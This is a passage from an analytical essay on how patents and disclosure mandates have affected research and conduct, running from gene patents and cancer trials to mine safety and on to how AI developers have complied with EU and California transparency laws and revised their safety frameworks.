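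She attributes the fall to the difficulty of making deals. Celera usually negotiated licences after a company had already paid for its research and so had little bargaining power. A company that asked earlier had to describe its idea to Celera, which could copy it. Even academics, who needed no licence, were wary. One scientist did not know whether the terms let her share the data with her own graduate students.

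### Patents on genes, and the lenient examiner

If a two-year contract held research back, a 20-year patent might be expected to hold it back more. In 2013 the US Supreme Court struck down patents on human genes, partly because it thought they would inhibit later innovation. Sampat and Williams (2019) tested that assumption in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*. American applicants had to list the DNA sequences they claimed, so Sampat and Williams could match each application to particular genes, and those genes to later papers, clinical trials and diagnostic tests.

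Scientists did more research on patented genes than on unpatented ones, but they had also done more research on those genes before anyone held a patent. Firms had filed on the genes that looked valuable, so a simple comparison could hide any harm from patents or even make it look like a benefit. The bias in the Celera study ran the other way. Celera was left with the less promising genes, which made a simple comparison exaggerate the harm.

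Sampat and Williams therefore compared only genes that appeared in at least one patent application. About 30% of these ended up in a granted patent. (The patent office never finally rejects an application, so applicants had either abandoned the unsuccessful ones or were still pursuing them.) Before 2001, when the application data start, the genes with and without granted patents had similar numbers of papers and clinical trials. The two groups remained similar afterwards, although about half of the genes in the granted group had a patent by 2005. In her 2017 review, Williams reports that these estimates are precise enough to rule out a fall as large as the one she had found for Celera.

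Similar histories are reassuring, but examiners might still have granted patents on the genes with the brightest prospects. The second approach deals with this by using an instrumental variable, the tool that Lerner had tried on countries' reforms. Some patent examiners approve applications more readily than others, and within a given technology and year, which examiner an application gets seems to have little to do with its merit. Drawing a lenient examiner makes a patent more likely but should not otherwise affect how much research a gene attracts. In its simplest form, the calculation is

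$$\text{effect of a patent} = \frac{\text{research (lenient)} - \text{research (strict)}}{\text{share patented (lenient)} - \text{share patented (strict)}}$$

In an invented example, lenient examiners grant patents on 40% of the genes they review, and strict examiners on 20%. The genes reviewed by lenient examiners later average 1.9 papers each, and those reviewed by strict examiners average 2.0. The choice of examiner changed whether a patent was granted for only 20 genes in every 100, so those 20 must account for the whole difference of 0.1 papers per gene. The estimated effect of a patent is therefore −0.1 / 0.2, or half a paper fewer per patented gene.

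The method requires examiners to differ enough in how often they grant patents. If the denominator is close to zero, a little noise in the numerator produces a huge estimate. The method also assumes that the examiner affects research only through the grant, which nobody can fully check. For example, a lenient examiner might also allow broader claims, and the estimate would then mix the effect of having a patent with the effect of having a broad one. The estimate applies only to borderline applications, because strong ones succeed and hopeless ones fail whichever examiner reads them.

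Sampat and Williams concluded from both approaches that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on follow-on research. The examiner estimates are less precise, so the conclusion relies mostly on the comparison of granted and ungranted applications.

The two gene studies most likely differ because Celera's contracts restricted everyone who used its database, while patents often have no effect in the laboratory. Celera's users had to accept the company's terms before they saw any data. The patent office publishes the sequence in an application, and any scientist can read it without asking. In a survey that Williams describes, only 5% of academic biomedical researchers regularly checked for patents relevant to their work. In another, companies admitted that they tolerated infringement by universities because suing was not worth the cost.

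The comparison groups may also explain some of the difference. Williams compared Celera's genes with genes that anyone could use for free. The ungranted genes in the patent study had applications on file, sometimes for years, and a cautious company might avoid a gene with a pending application as readily as a patented one. If so, the two groups would look alike even though patenting had discouraged work on both. Celera had also applied for patents on its genes, and most of those applications failed, so fear of patents may be part of the effect Williams measured.

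The contrast matters for AI rules because a legal department can handle some duties on its own, as with Japan's new patent claims, while other duties prevent a team from continuing its work until it has met them. A test that engineers must pass before releasing a model is more like Celera's contract than like a gene patent.

### Judges drawn by computer

A result about genes may not carry over to phones or engines. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2014) covers every field by studying the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which has heard all American patent appeals since 1982. A computer program draws three judges for each case, and the majority decides. The data contain 1,357 decisions on 1,258 patents up to 2008, and the court invalidated at least part of the patent in 39% of these decisions.

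Comparing patents that survived with patents that were invalidated would be misleading. When a technology is becoming more valuable, its owner spends more to defend the patent, and other inventors build on it more. Surviving patents would therefore attract more follow-on work even if patents did nothing to encourage it, and this would hide any effect patents have in blocking that work.

The random draw gets around this because the judges disagree so much. The most patent-friendly voted to invalidate in 24% of cases and the most sceptical in 76%. Galasso and Schankerman turned each panel into a predicted chance of invalidation. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the three judges' rates of voting to invalidate, the chance that at least two of them do so is

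$$f_1 f_2 f_3 + f_1 f_2 (1 - f_3) + f_1 (1 - f_2) f_3 + (1 - f_1) f_2 f_3$$

A panel with rates of 25%, 30% and 40% has a predicted chance of about 24%, and one with rates of 40%, 50% and 60% has a predicted chance of 50%. The two economists left the judges' votes in a case out of the rates for that case, so that the patent's particular features could not affect its prediction. The patent's age, field, number of claims and earlier citations were unrelated to the panel it drew, as expected if the draw was random.

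A panel one standard deviation more sceptical than average raised the chance of invalidation by about 5 percentage points. With an effect that modest, it takes more than a thousand cases to learn much.

The outcome was how often other owners' patents cited the disputed patent in the five years after the ruling. Citations normally can't be used to compare patented with unpatented inventions, since only patents receive them. But inventors must cite a relevant earlier patent even after a court has struck it down, so upheld and invalidated patents can still be compared.

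Invalidating a patent raised citations to it by about 50%. The increase began two years after the ruling, about when new research would start to produce applications, whereas publicity from the case would have raised citations at once. All of the increase came from small firms citing patents that large firms had owned. Invalidation had an effect in computers and communications, electronics and medical instruments, but none in drugs, chemicals or mechanical inventions. It made no detectable difference for most patents, so the 50% average comes from a small group with a very large response.

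Galasso and Schankerman offer a model of why blocking is so uneven. Two small companies could each develop a follow-on product, but there is room for only one to do so profitably. The owner of the earlier patent does not know how much the product is worth. Suppose it costs 90 million dollars to develop and is worth either 100 million or 160 million. A developer would accept a licence fee of 10 million in either case, but a fee of 70 million only if the product is worth 160 million. If the chance of the higher value is above one in seven, the owner earns more by demanding 70 million, and products worth 100 million are not developed.

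Without a patent, nobody needs a licence, but each company may hold back for fear that the other will invest too. In the model's equilibrium, each invests with probability 2(v − c)/v, where v is the product's value and c its cost. This probability is 20% for the less valuable product and 87.5% for the other, so the chance that at least one company invests is 36% for the less valuable product and 98% for the other.

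| Chance that the product has the higher value | Product developed, with patent | Product developed, without patent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 39% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |

A patent helps when its owner can guess what the product is worth, because it lets one company go ahead without a rival, but it blocks the product when the owner can't. In electronics, many firms own pieces of the same product and deals are harder to strike, so it makes sense that the effect appeared there.

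Patents that reach an appeal court are more valuable than most and probably give others more to build on, so the 50% would be too high for an ordinary patent. Losing a patent in court also differs from never having had one, since the owner had already done the research expecting protection. Citations are also only an indirect measure of later innovation, so Galasso and Schankerman checked them against regulators' public records of new products in two fields. The records matched the citations, with invalidation making a difference for medical instruments but not for drugs.

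In her review, Williams counts the result for drugs as support for the finding on genes, because most gene patents fall into the broad category of drugs and medicine. The two results agree less closely than that suggests, because Galasso and Schankerman group biotechnology with medical instruments, a category in which they did find blocking.

### Cancer drugs and the patent clock

None of these studies shows whether longer protection brings more research in the first place. The best evidence on that from a single market comes from cancer drugs. Companies file for a patent before they begin clinical trials, so each year of trials leaves one less year of protected sales. Regulators usually want proof that patients live longer, which takes more time to get when patients already survive for many years.

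*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) illustrates this with two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A biotechnology company funded a three-year trial in patients with metastatic cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body. The US National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial in patients with localised cancer, which has not spread.

Long trials put off everyone to some extent, since society also prefers a treatment sooner. To isolate the extra reluctance of firms, the three economists compare the firm's protected years with all the years in which the drug is useful:

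$$\text{protected share} = \frac{1-\delta}{1-\eta\delta}\left(\eta^{t} - \eta^{T}\delta^{\,T-t}\right)$$

T is the patent term and t is the number of years between the patent filing and the first sale. The discount factor δ is the weight society gives to next year's benefits relative to this year's. η is 1 if the firm is as patient as society and below 1 if it is less patient. The table uses a δ of 0.95 and, for the impatient firm, an η of 0.95.

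| | 3 years before sale | 18 years before sale |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year patent, patient firm | 58% | 10% |
| Patent that never expires, impatient firm | 44% | 20% |
| 20-year patent, impatient firm | 36% | 4% |

The share falls with delay in every row. A short patent term discourages long projects, but so does impatience, even if the patent never expires. We therefore can't tell which of the two is responsible from the fact that companies avoid long trials.

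To look for that avoidance, Budish and colleagues compared research across 201 groups of cancer patients, defined by the organ where the disease began and how far it had spread. They used a National Cancer Institute registry to find which groups could enrol in each trial between 1973 and 2011, and cancer records to find how long patients in each group survived. The registry lists nearly 12,000 trials open to patients with metastatic cancer, which has a five-year survival rate of about 10%. About 10,000 trials were open to patients with regional cancer, which has spread only nearby and has a survival rate of about 50%, and about 6,000 to patients with localised cancer, where the rate is about 70%. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

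Groups with a survival rate ten percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials, and adjusting for the number of patients hardly changed this. But this could be because outcomes for early cancers are harder to improve, or because their patients are less willing to pay for a new drug. Surrogate endpoints, early signs of benefit that regulators accept in place of longer survival, make it possible to test these explanations. For leukaemia and other blood cancers, companies can usually rely on blood cell counts and similar measures, so a trial need not last longer just because patients live longer. Among these cancers, the number of trials rose slightly with survival instead of falling.

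If difficult science or weak demand explained the general pattern, blood cancers should have shown it too. The comparison still assumes that blood cancers and solid tumours would otherwise have had the same relationship between survival and research. This assumption plays the same role as parallel trends, and it is a strong one because the two groups of disease are rather different.

A second comparison, between publicly and privately funded trials, supports the same reading. Both became rarer as survival rose, but privately funded trials declined significantly more steeply, as the formula predicts for firms that lose protected years. The registry lists a sponsor for only about half the trials, which would bias the comparison if the gaps were related to survival, but Budish and colleagues see no reason why they should be. The history of prevention drugs also fits. Regulators had approved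 six, and each had relied on a surrogate endpoint or on publicly funded trials.

Extending the blood-cancer comparison to all cancers, they estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of delay. In her review, Williams uses the same comparison to estimate that each extra year of delay reduces research investment by 7% to 23%. Bertolotti's estimate for a year of protection under the 1995 reform, about 21%, falls within that range. The match is weaker support than it looks, because a year of delay does more than remove a year of protection. It also makes the trial more expensive and postpones income, which an impatient firm dislikes most of all. The 7% to 23% range would measure the effect of the patent term alone only if neither mattered. It might also include researchers who moved from one cancer to another, although Williams thinks drug companies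 have enough money to avoid having to choose.

### What made these designs work

Celera was a single company, so a study that counted companies would have had one treated case and no way to distinguish its effect from chance. Williams's study was possible because it counted genes instead, 1,682 of them. Using units smaller than the company matters even more in AI, which has about a dozen leading developers. Each has many models and releases, and may test each of them for several different risks. These units are not fully independent, though. Celera's genes all shared the same lawyers, prices and reputation, so a thousand more genes would have made the estimate for Celera more precise without showing what a different company's terms would have done.

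Something close to chance also has to decide which units a rule affects. Computers assigned judges at random, and the assignment of patent examiners was close to random. The order in which the public project reached Celera's genes was less obviously random, so Williams had to show that earlier papers on a gene did not predict when the project reached it. The cancer study had no random assignment, because how long patients live depends on the disease, so its estimate is the hardest to interpret. Governments rarely expose companies to AI rules at random, although a regulator would do so if it assigned its auditors at random.

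The cancer study also needed a list of research that could have been done but was not. Doctors had classified cancers by organ and stage whether or not anyone was developing a drug for them, so the study could identify groups with few trials as easily as groups with thousands. The genome provides a similar list, since it includes the many genes that nobody has written a paper about. Williams (2015), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, points out that most industries have no such list. Galasso and Schankerman had none either, so they could count only the follow-on patents that inventors filed.

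The nearest equivalent for AI would be a grid of every model against every serious risk, with an empty square for each test nobody ran. For most squares, public documents would show a test only if the developer chose to report it. An empty square would also need explaining, as a cancer with few trials did. A developer might have skipped the test to save time before a release, or because the model was too weak to pose the risk, and a safety law is meant to change only the first of these.

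## Did forced disclosure change conduct in other fields?

The patent studies discussed so far measured the effects of protection, but AI laws mostly require disclosure. Patent law also requires inventors to publish how their inventions work, and in 2000 the United States moved publication earlier. Economists have studied that change closely and disagree about whether it led firms to do more research or less. Governments and companies have also imposed disclosure on clinical trials, mines and crowdfunding campaigns, where researchers could sometimes observe conduct more directly.

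### Publishing patent applications after 18 months

Before November 2000, the US patent office kept applications secret until it granted a patent, and failed applications never became public. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required the office to publish applications 18 months after filing, though inventors who sought no patents abroad could opt out. In a letter to the Senate, Nobel laureates had argued that early publication would weaken small inventors' protection against large multinationals.

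Disclosure can discourage research by the firm that has to disclose, because rivals learn what it is working on. It can also help other firms, which can build on the idea or drop a project that someone else has already finished. Williams calls these the incentive effect and the enablement effect. When she reviewed the evidence in 2017, she knew of no study that had measured the new law's effect on research spending.

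As Williams reports, Stuart Graham and Deepak Hegde found that 85% of the applicants who could have opted out and kept their applications secret let the patent office publish them. Most of them therefore can't have expected early publication to hurt them much. But the figure covers only people who had decided to patent, and an inventor who feared disclosure enough could have chosen not to apply.

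Hegde and Luo (2018), in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, looked for the enablement effect in biomedical licensing. After the law, companies were more likely to license an invention before the office granted the patent, often shortly after the 18-month publication, and licences came about ten months sooner on average. The timing is persuasive evidence that publication caused the change, because a general upturn in biomedical deals would not be expected to follow each application's publication date. This is evidence of faster deals, but not necessarily of more inventions.

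### Twin patents

To study later inventions, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared 316,563 US patents, with applications filed between 1998 and 2003, to their European counterparts. The European office had published applications at 18 months since the 1970s, so the law changed when the US patents became public but did not affect the European ones. This difference-in-differences design has an unusually good comparison group because the two patents in each pair describe the same invention.

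After the law, citations to the American twins from other inventors' patents rose by 14.7% over ten years, relative to the European twins. The wait for the first few citations fell by 25% to 29%, but some of that drop is automatic, because nobody can cite a document before it is public. The rise in citations is better evidence, because Hegde and colleagues started counting when each patent became visible. The results hardly changed when they left out patents filed in the year between enactment and the effective date, in case inventors had anticipated the law.

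Hegde and colleagues argue that the law gave American readers new information even though the European office had already published these inventions, because few inventors search foreign patent offices. If they are right, the law should have mattered more for inventions with a Japanese twin, which the Japanese office published in Japanese. The wait for a first citation did fall more relative to Japanese twins (37%) than relative to European ones (20% in the matching calculation). Firms' citations to their own earlier patents, which they already knew about, showed no consistent change.

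The law may also have reduced duplicate research. Moderately related patents became more similar, but the most similar ones became about 2% less so, as would be expected if inventors saw rivals' applications and avoided duplicating them. The 2% drop is less certain because it disappeared when Hegde and colleagues compared the patents' text instead of their technical classifications.

### One law, two opposite results for research budgets

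Hegde and colleagues also studied research spending at listed American firms from 1998 to 2003. Early publication affected firms the most in fields where the patent office had been slow, because they could read rivals' applications much sooner and rivals could read theirs. A firm with exposure one standard deviation higher, which meant publication about 16 months sooner, raised its research spending by 4% after the law.

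Valentine (2019), in *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?*, studied the same law and found the reverse. She compared firms whose applications had typically taken more than 18 months to become public with other firms, from five years before the change to five years after. The firms with the longer delays cut their research spending relative to their size by 10% to 13%. The largest quarter of firms made no cut, so the fall came from the smaller ones, much as the Nobel laureates had feared.

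The collapse of the internet boom in 2000 could have distorted the results of both studies. Valentine's result held when she left out high-tech firms, and the affected firms in her study did not cut spending on rent, which they probably would have done in a general slump. In the other study, Hegde and colleagues found that the most and least exposed firms had similar trends before the law.

A better explanation is that the two comparisons measure different things. Suppose, as an invented example, that a firm's research rises by 0.5% for each month sooner it can read its rivals' applications, and falls by 0.3% for each month sooner they can read its own:

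$$\text{change in research} = 0.5 \times \text{months (rivals)} - 0.3 \times \text{months (own)}$$

If everyone's applications in a field appear 16 months sooner, research rises by 3.2%, because the 8% gain from rivals' earlier disclosure outweighs the 4.8% loss from a firm's own. If only one of two firms with the same field and rivals has its applications appear 16 months sooner, its research falls by 4.8% relative to the other's. Hegde and colleagues ranked firms by how slow their fields were, which is close to the first comparison. Valentine sorted firms by their own delays, which is closer to the second.

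Kim (2019), in *Mandatory corporate patent disclosures and innovation*, found both effects. Firms did more research when the law gave them access to the science in other firms' applications, and less when their own applications risked giving away their business plans. The choice of sample probably matters as well, because Hegde and colleagues left out firms with annual sales below $10 million, and Valentine found that smaller firms made the cuts. Valentine's sorting also has a weakness, since a firm's own delays partly reflect its lawyers and filing strategy.

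Kim also found that the firms with the most to lose rewrote their applications to make business information harder to extract. They complied with the law but disclosed less than lawmakers intended, and an AI developer could do the same with a vaguely worded transparency report.

### Declaring a trial's purpose in advance

A clinical trial measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. If researchers can choose the main outcome after seeing the data, they can nearly always find one that improved. Registration is meant to stop this by making them declare the main outcome publicly beforehand. The main American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000.

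Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

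In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other heart-related measure improved significantly. If the researchers had been free to promote that measure, as they were under the old rules, around half of the trials could have claimed a benefit, close to the 57% that did before 2000.

The match is striking, but the study has no comparison group. Registration began for all the trials at about the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some explanations, such as a shift toward testing drugs against effective rivals instead of placebos. They could not rule out that the drugs had become less promising, and approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998. Later patients may also have been receiving better ordinary care, which would leave less room for a new drug to help. And by the start dates that Kaplan and Irvin list, 18 of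 the 25 later trials had begun before 2000, so registration came too late to change their design, though it might have limited what the researchers reported.

Compliance has been slow. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review that pooled 19 studies, estimated that the share of published trials that had registered at all rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. A 2007 law went beyond registration and required many sponsors to post a summary of their results within a year of finishing a trial. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) checked 12,240 cancer trials. Of those that had ended by 2007, 5.1% reported results within two years, compared with 39.1% of those that ended in 2017. Across the whole period, almost 40% had reported no results anywhere.

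*The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the 2007 law exempts many studies from reporting results, including the earliest safety trials of new drugs, so a missing result is not always a violation. If exempt and covered trials were otherwise alike, the exempt trials would provide the comparison group that Kaplan and Irvin lacked.

### Mine-safety records in annual reports

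The mandate with the best evidence of changed conduct required companies to disclose information that was already public. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, required companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include the safety records of any US mines they operate. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, already published those records on its website, but the law put them where investors and directors would see them.

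*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners do not. After the law, citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the covered mines relative to the others. Output per worker fell by about 0.9%, a sign that the companies had improved safety by working more slowly. Merely becoming better at arguing with inspectors would not explain that drop.

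The law's timing weakens the comparison. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010, three months before the law. The mine's owner was a listed company, and other listed companies may have tightened their procedures for fear of similar publicity. The comparison isolates the law's effect only if privately owned mines reacted to the disaster just as strongly.

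### Kickstarter's rule on AI

In August 2023, the crowdfunding platform Kickstarter began requiring creators to state whether and how they had used AI in their projects. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, analysed 35,832 campaigns that closed within about a year of the change. They used keywords in the campaign descriptions to identify AI-related projects and compared them with the rest. After the rule, the AI-related projects raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers than they otherwise would have.

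The effect on backers is large, but Wang and Liang did not measure whether creators used less AI. A creator who expects to lose 40% of the money has as much reason to hide AI use as to give it up, and either choice would reduce the number of disclosures.

The study's figures suggest the gap could be wide. Its keywords picked out about 5,300 projects. If these were spread evenly over the two years, around 3,000 closed after the rule took effect, but only 1,220 projects in that period carried a disclosure. Some of the rest had launched before the rule applied, and others only mentioned AI. Nobody knows how many creators used AI without disclosing it.

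In a second analysis, Wang and Liang compared projects that disclosed AI use with similar projects that did not, assuming that creators were truthful. They point out that Kickstarter can suspend projects and ban creators who lie, and argue that any hidden use would make their estimate too small. That is less clear if the creators who disclosed were mainly those whose AI use was too obvious to hide. Backers punished heavy AI use the most, so the estimate would then be too large for creators in general.

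### Who kept the record

Christensen and colleagues could measure conduct because federal inspectors, not the mining companies, issued the citations that were the main record of it. The law has long required inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year, whoever owns it, and they had no reason to count violations differently because a company now had to publish the total. The injury figures are less reliable, since mine operators report injuries themselves and an embarrassed company might report fewer. But citations fell by a similar amount, so under-reporting is unlikely to explain the whole drop in injuries.

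The trial registration rule changed both researchers' conduct and the way it was measured. Before 2000, researchers decided what counted as the main outcome, and afterwards the registry fixed their choice. Kickstarter had an accurate record of every pledge, but its record of AI use came from the creators and began only when the rule took effect.

An independent record is not enough by itself to show whether a law changed companies' conduct. Companies reported their research budgets in audited accounts before and after the patent law, but economists reached opposite conclusions from those accounts because they chose different comparison groups.

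## Have AI disclosure laws changed what developers publish?

The AI laws mostly require developers to publish information, so public documents are the first place to look for an effect. In Europe, large developers now publish a kind of document that did not exist before the AI Act, although the best-known companies took most of a year to start. There is much weaker evidence that the laws changed safety frameworks, which developers were already publishing voluntarily.

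California's SB 53 requires transparency reports from every company that has trained a model above the law's compute threshold. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) lists seven basic items for these reports: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, its types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Only large developers must also include risk summaries and publish a safety framework. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the framework must cover how they use outside evaluators, protect unreleased model weights and govern their own use of their models.

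The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish less. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that they send much of the comparable information directly to regulators. The main public document is a summary of the content used to train the model. California's own training data law, AB 2013, took effect on the same day as SB 53.

### Europe's training-data summaries

The EU's training-content summary is the easiest case to judge. The AI Office published the template for it in July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish began, and without the AI Act companies would have produced almost none of these documents. They might still have published some of the same information elsewhere.

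The duty to publish a summary of training content applied to new models from 2 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later, and Google and Mistral released major models that autumn. In December, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summary for any of these models, only brief descriptions in the OpenAI and Google model cards. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They found four summaries, all from smaller developers or public projects, and a fifth document from Microsoft that resembled one, but nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

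Fines became possible on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 carries the date 29 July and its summary for GPT-5.2 the date 30 July, although GPT-5.2 had been on sale since December. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, has kept counting:

| When | Summaries found | Models that seemed to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | Not counted |
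| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Late 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The August figures come from AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the latest figures come from its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

These dates suggest that large developers responded more to the threat of fines than to the duty itself. A study that compared the months before and after August 2025, with data ending that winter, would have found almost no effect on them. The developers may also have needed time to work out a new template, as Google and OpenAI told journalists in January, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI finished summaries for two models of different ages in the same week.

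The later growth in published summaries has only kept pace with new models, since the summaries found were 66% of the apparent total in August and 63% in late 2026. These shares are rough because nobody has settled how many models one summary can cover. For example, the Lab lists GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra as missing summaries, although GPT-5.6 Luna has one. If Luna's summary also covers the other two, they should not be on the list.

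The break is sharper for Anthropic. The Lab found summaries for the company's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, but none for six earlier models, from Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, that the Lab believes also needed one. Anthropic seems to have started with its newer releases and not gone back to the earlier ones.

### What the summaries contain

Blankvoort and Pandit graded each summary on 242 points, giving 1, 0.5 or 0 for each. They weighted the points by importance and averaged them into one grade for transparency and one for usefulness to people such as copyright holders. In January the summary for Apertus, a Swiss public project, was the best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's summary for Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. In answer to the template's question about whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it followed all relevant laws on personal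 information.

The large developers' summaries have mostly earned middling or poor grades. All six OpenAI summaries that the Lab has graded received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and seven of Anthropic's eight received C and D+. Most companies named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used. As of August, the Lab had found no developer that listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Maynard, who compares the summaries on a personal website, found that Google had answered only three of six questions about its sources.

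A company could comply fully with the law and still get a C, because Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who went further. The drop from the January grades also does not show that quality fell, because the first to publish included open projects that want people to see their data, while the later ones were companies that guard theirs.

The more useful test would compare each summary with what the same company had already published about the same model. If a field only repeats the model card, the law has added no information there. Regulators may also push developers to disclose more. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, so earlier summaries may understate what enforcement eventually produces.

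### A California law with no stated penalty

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish 12 categories of information about their training data. A legal update on Mondaq points out that the law's text sets no specific penalty, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published something around the time it took effect. All three were later months behind with their European summaries.

Fear of fines therefore can't be the whole explanation. The most likely other factor is how much each law requires. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), OpenAI met California's requirement with a short summary covering all 12 categories, while Anthropic's was more structured. OpenAI's entry on synthetic data reads, "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes a single brief statement from Google covering products from Search and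 YouTube to Gemini. A company can write a brief statement like these in an afternoon, whereas the EU's template has separate fields for crawlers, licensed data and user data.

This comparison covers only three companies and two laws, so it only suggests that companies comply quickly when compliance is easy. The date of a company's first filing is also a poor measure of how well a disclosure law works. AB 2013 did much better than the AI Act by that measure, but even the most detailed of the California documents is too general for a copyright holder to act on.

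### Safety frameworks before and after SB 53

It is harder to tell whether disclosure laws changed safety frameworks, because many companies already had them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish one, and twelve did. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%.

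These scores provide a baseline from before SB 53 took effect, but they measure how far companies are from good risk management, and a company could satisfy SB 53 with a low score. The criteria also cover what a company promised, which may differ from what it did. Stelling and colleagues noticed that some companies had weakened their frameworks over time, and that without a list of changes, outsiders could not tell whether a revision was a sensible update or a weaker commitment.

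In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined whether developers disclose material changes to their frameworks. Zhu collected every public version of the twelve frameworks that could be retrieved, 43 in all, and followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A commitment is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, however loosely. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who carried it out, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. For each material change, Zhu checked whether a reader of the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would have learned of the change.

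A change was announced if the account identified it and its direction, partially announced if the account named only the topic, and silent if the account left it out. With A, P and S for the numbers of each, and M for the total, the silent revision rate has two versions:

$$\text{strict rate} = \frac{S + P}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{lenient rate} = \frac{S}{M}$$

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy between versions 2.2 and 3.0. Its account of the revision announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and left out 27. The share of unannounced changes is 67% (58 of 86) on a strict count, which includes the partially announced changes, and 31% (27 of 86) on a lenient count, which excludes them. Across the eight revisions that came with an account, the strict rate was 64% (252 of 392 changes) and the lenient rate was 30% (118 of 392). Companies partially announced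 about a third of all changes, telling readers roughly where to look but not what had changed.

Companies mostly loosened their commitments. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. Zhu's rules count a change that both weakens and strengthens a commitment as a weakening, but leaving those out only lowers the share to 70%. On the strict measure, companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures are 33% and 30%, so companies seem to mention the topics they have loosened about as often as those they have tightened, but are vaguer about the direction of the change.

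### Did silence fall after January 2026?

SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material modification to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu therefore split the revisions at 1 January 2026, by the date of the later version. The strict rate was 60% before (92 of 153 changes) and 67% after (160 of 239). Taken at face value, silence increased. The breakdown by company shows why the comparison can't carry that conclusion:

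| Developer | Unidentified changes before 2026 | Unidentified changes from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44 of 79 (56%) | 58 of 86 (67%) |
| Google DeepMind | 24 of 32 (75%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| OpenAI | 24 of 42 (57%) | None traced |
| Meta | None traced | 54 of 81 (67%) |
| Microsoft | None traced | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Naver | None traced | 17 of 24 (71%) |

Only two companies appear on both sides of the comparison, and they moved in opposite directions. Together they went from 61% to 63%, a negligible change. Most of the overall rise comes from Meta, Microsoft and Naver, whose first traced revisions happened to fall in 2026. With three revisions on one side and five on the other, one more changelog could shift the result by several points.

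Even with many more revisions, this measure would be a poor test of SB 53, because the law requires companies to justify their changes and Zhu measured whether they listed them. The EU's code of practice requires a changelog explaining how and why a framework changed. A company could fully meet both requirements in general terms without lowering its rate of unlisted changes. Zhu proposes a legal duty to list every material change and its direction, and the measure could detect the effects of a law like that.

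The coding also has weaknesses. Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first pass, and other runs and versions of Claude checked it. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no human coded the changes independently. The models agreed well on which changes were material, but poorly on whether a company had announced a change or only partly announced it. On a sample of fifty, two of the models produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so the general level is probably about right. It is still awkward that an Anthropic model graded Anthropic's own framework.

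The sample also leaves out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu checked one of these and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while the changelog and version history fully identified only three. Including the redlined revisions would improve Anthropic's record, but it would not settle whether the form of an account matters in general, because a permutation test could not distinguish the gap between prose announcements and itemised changelogs from chance.

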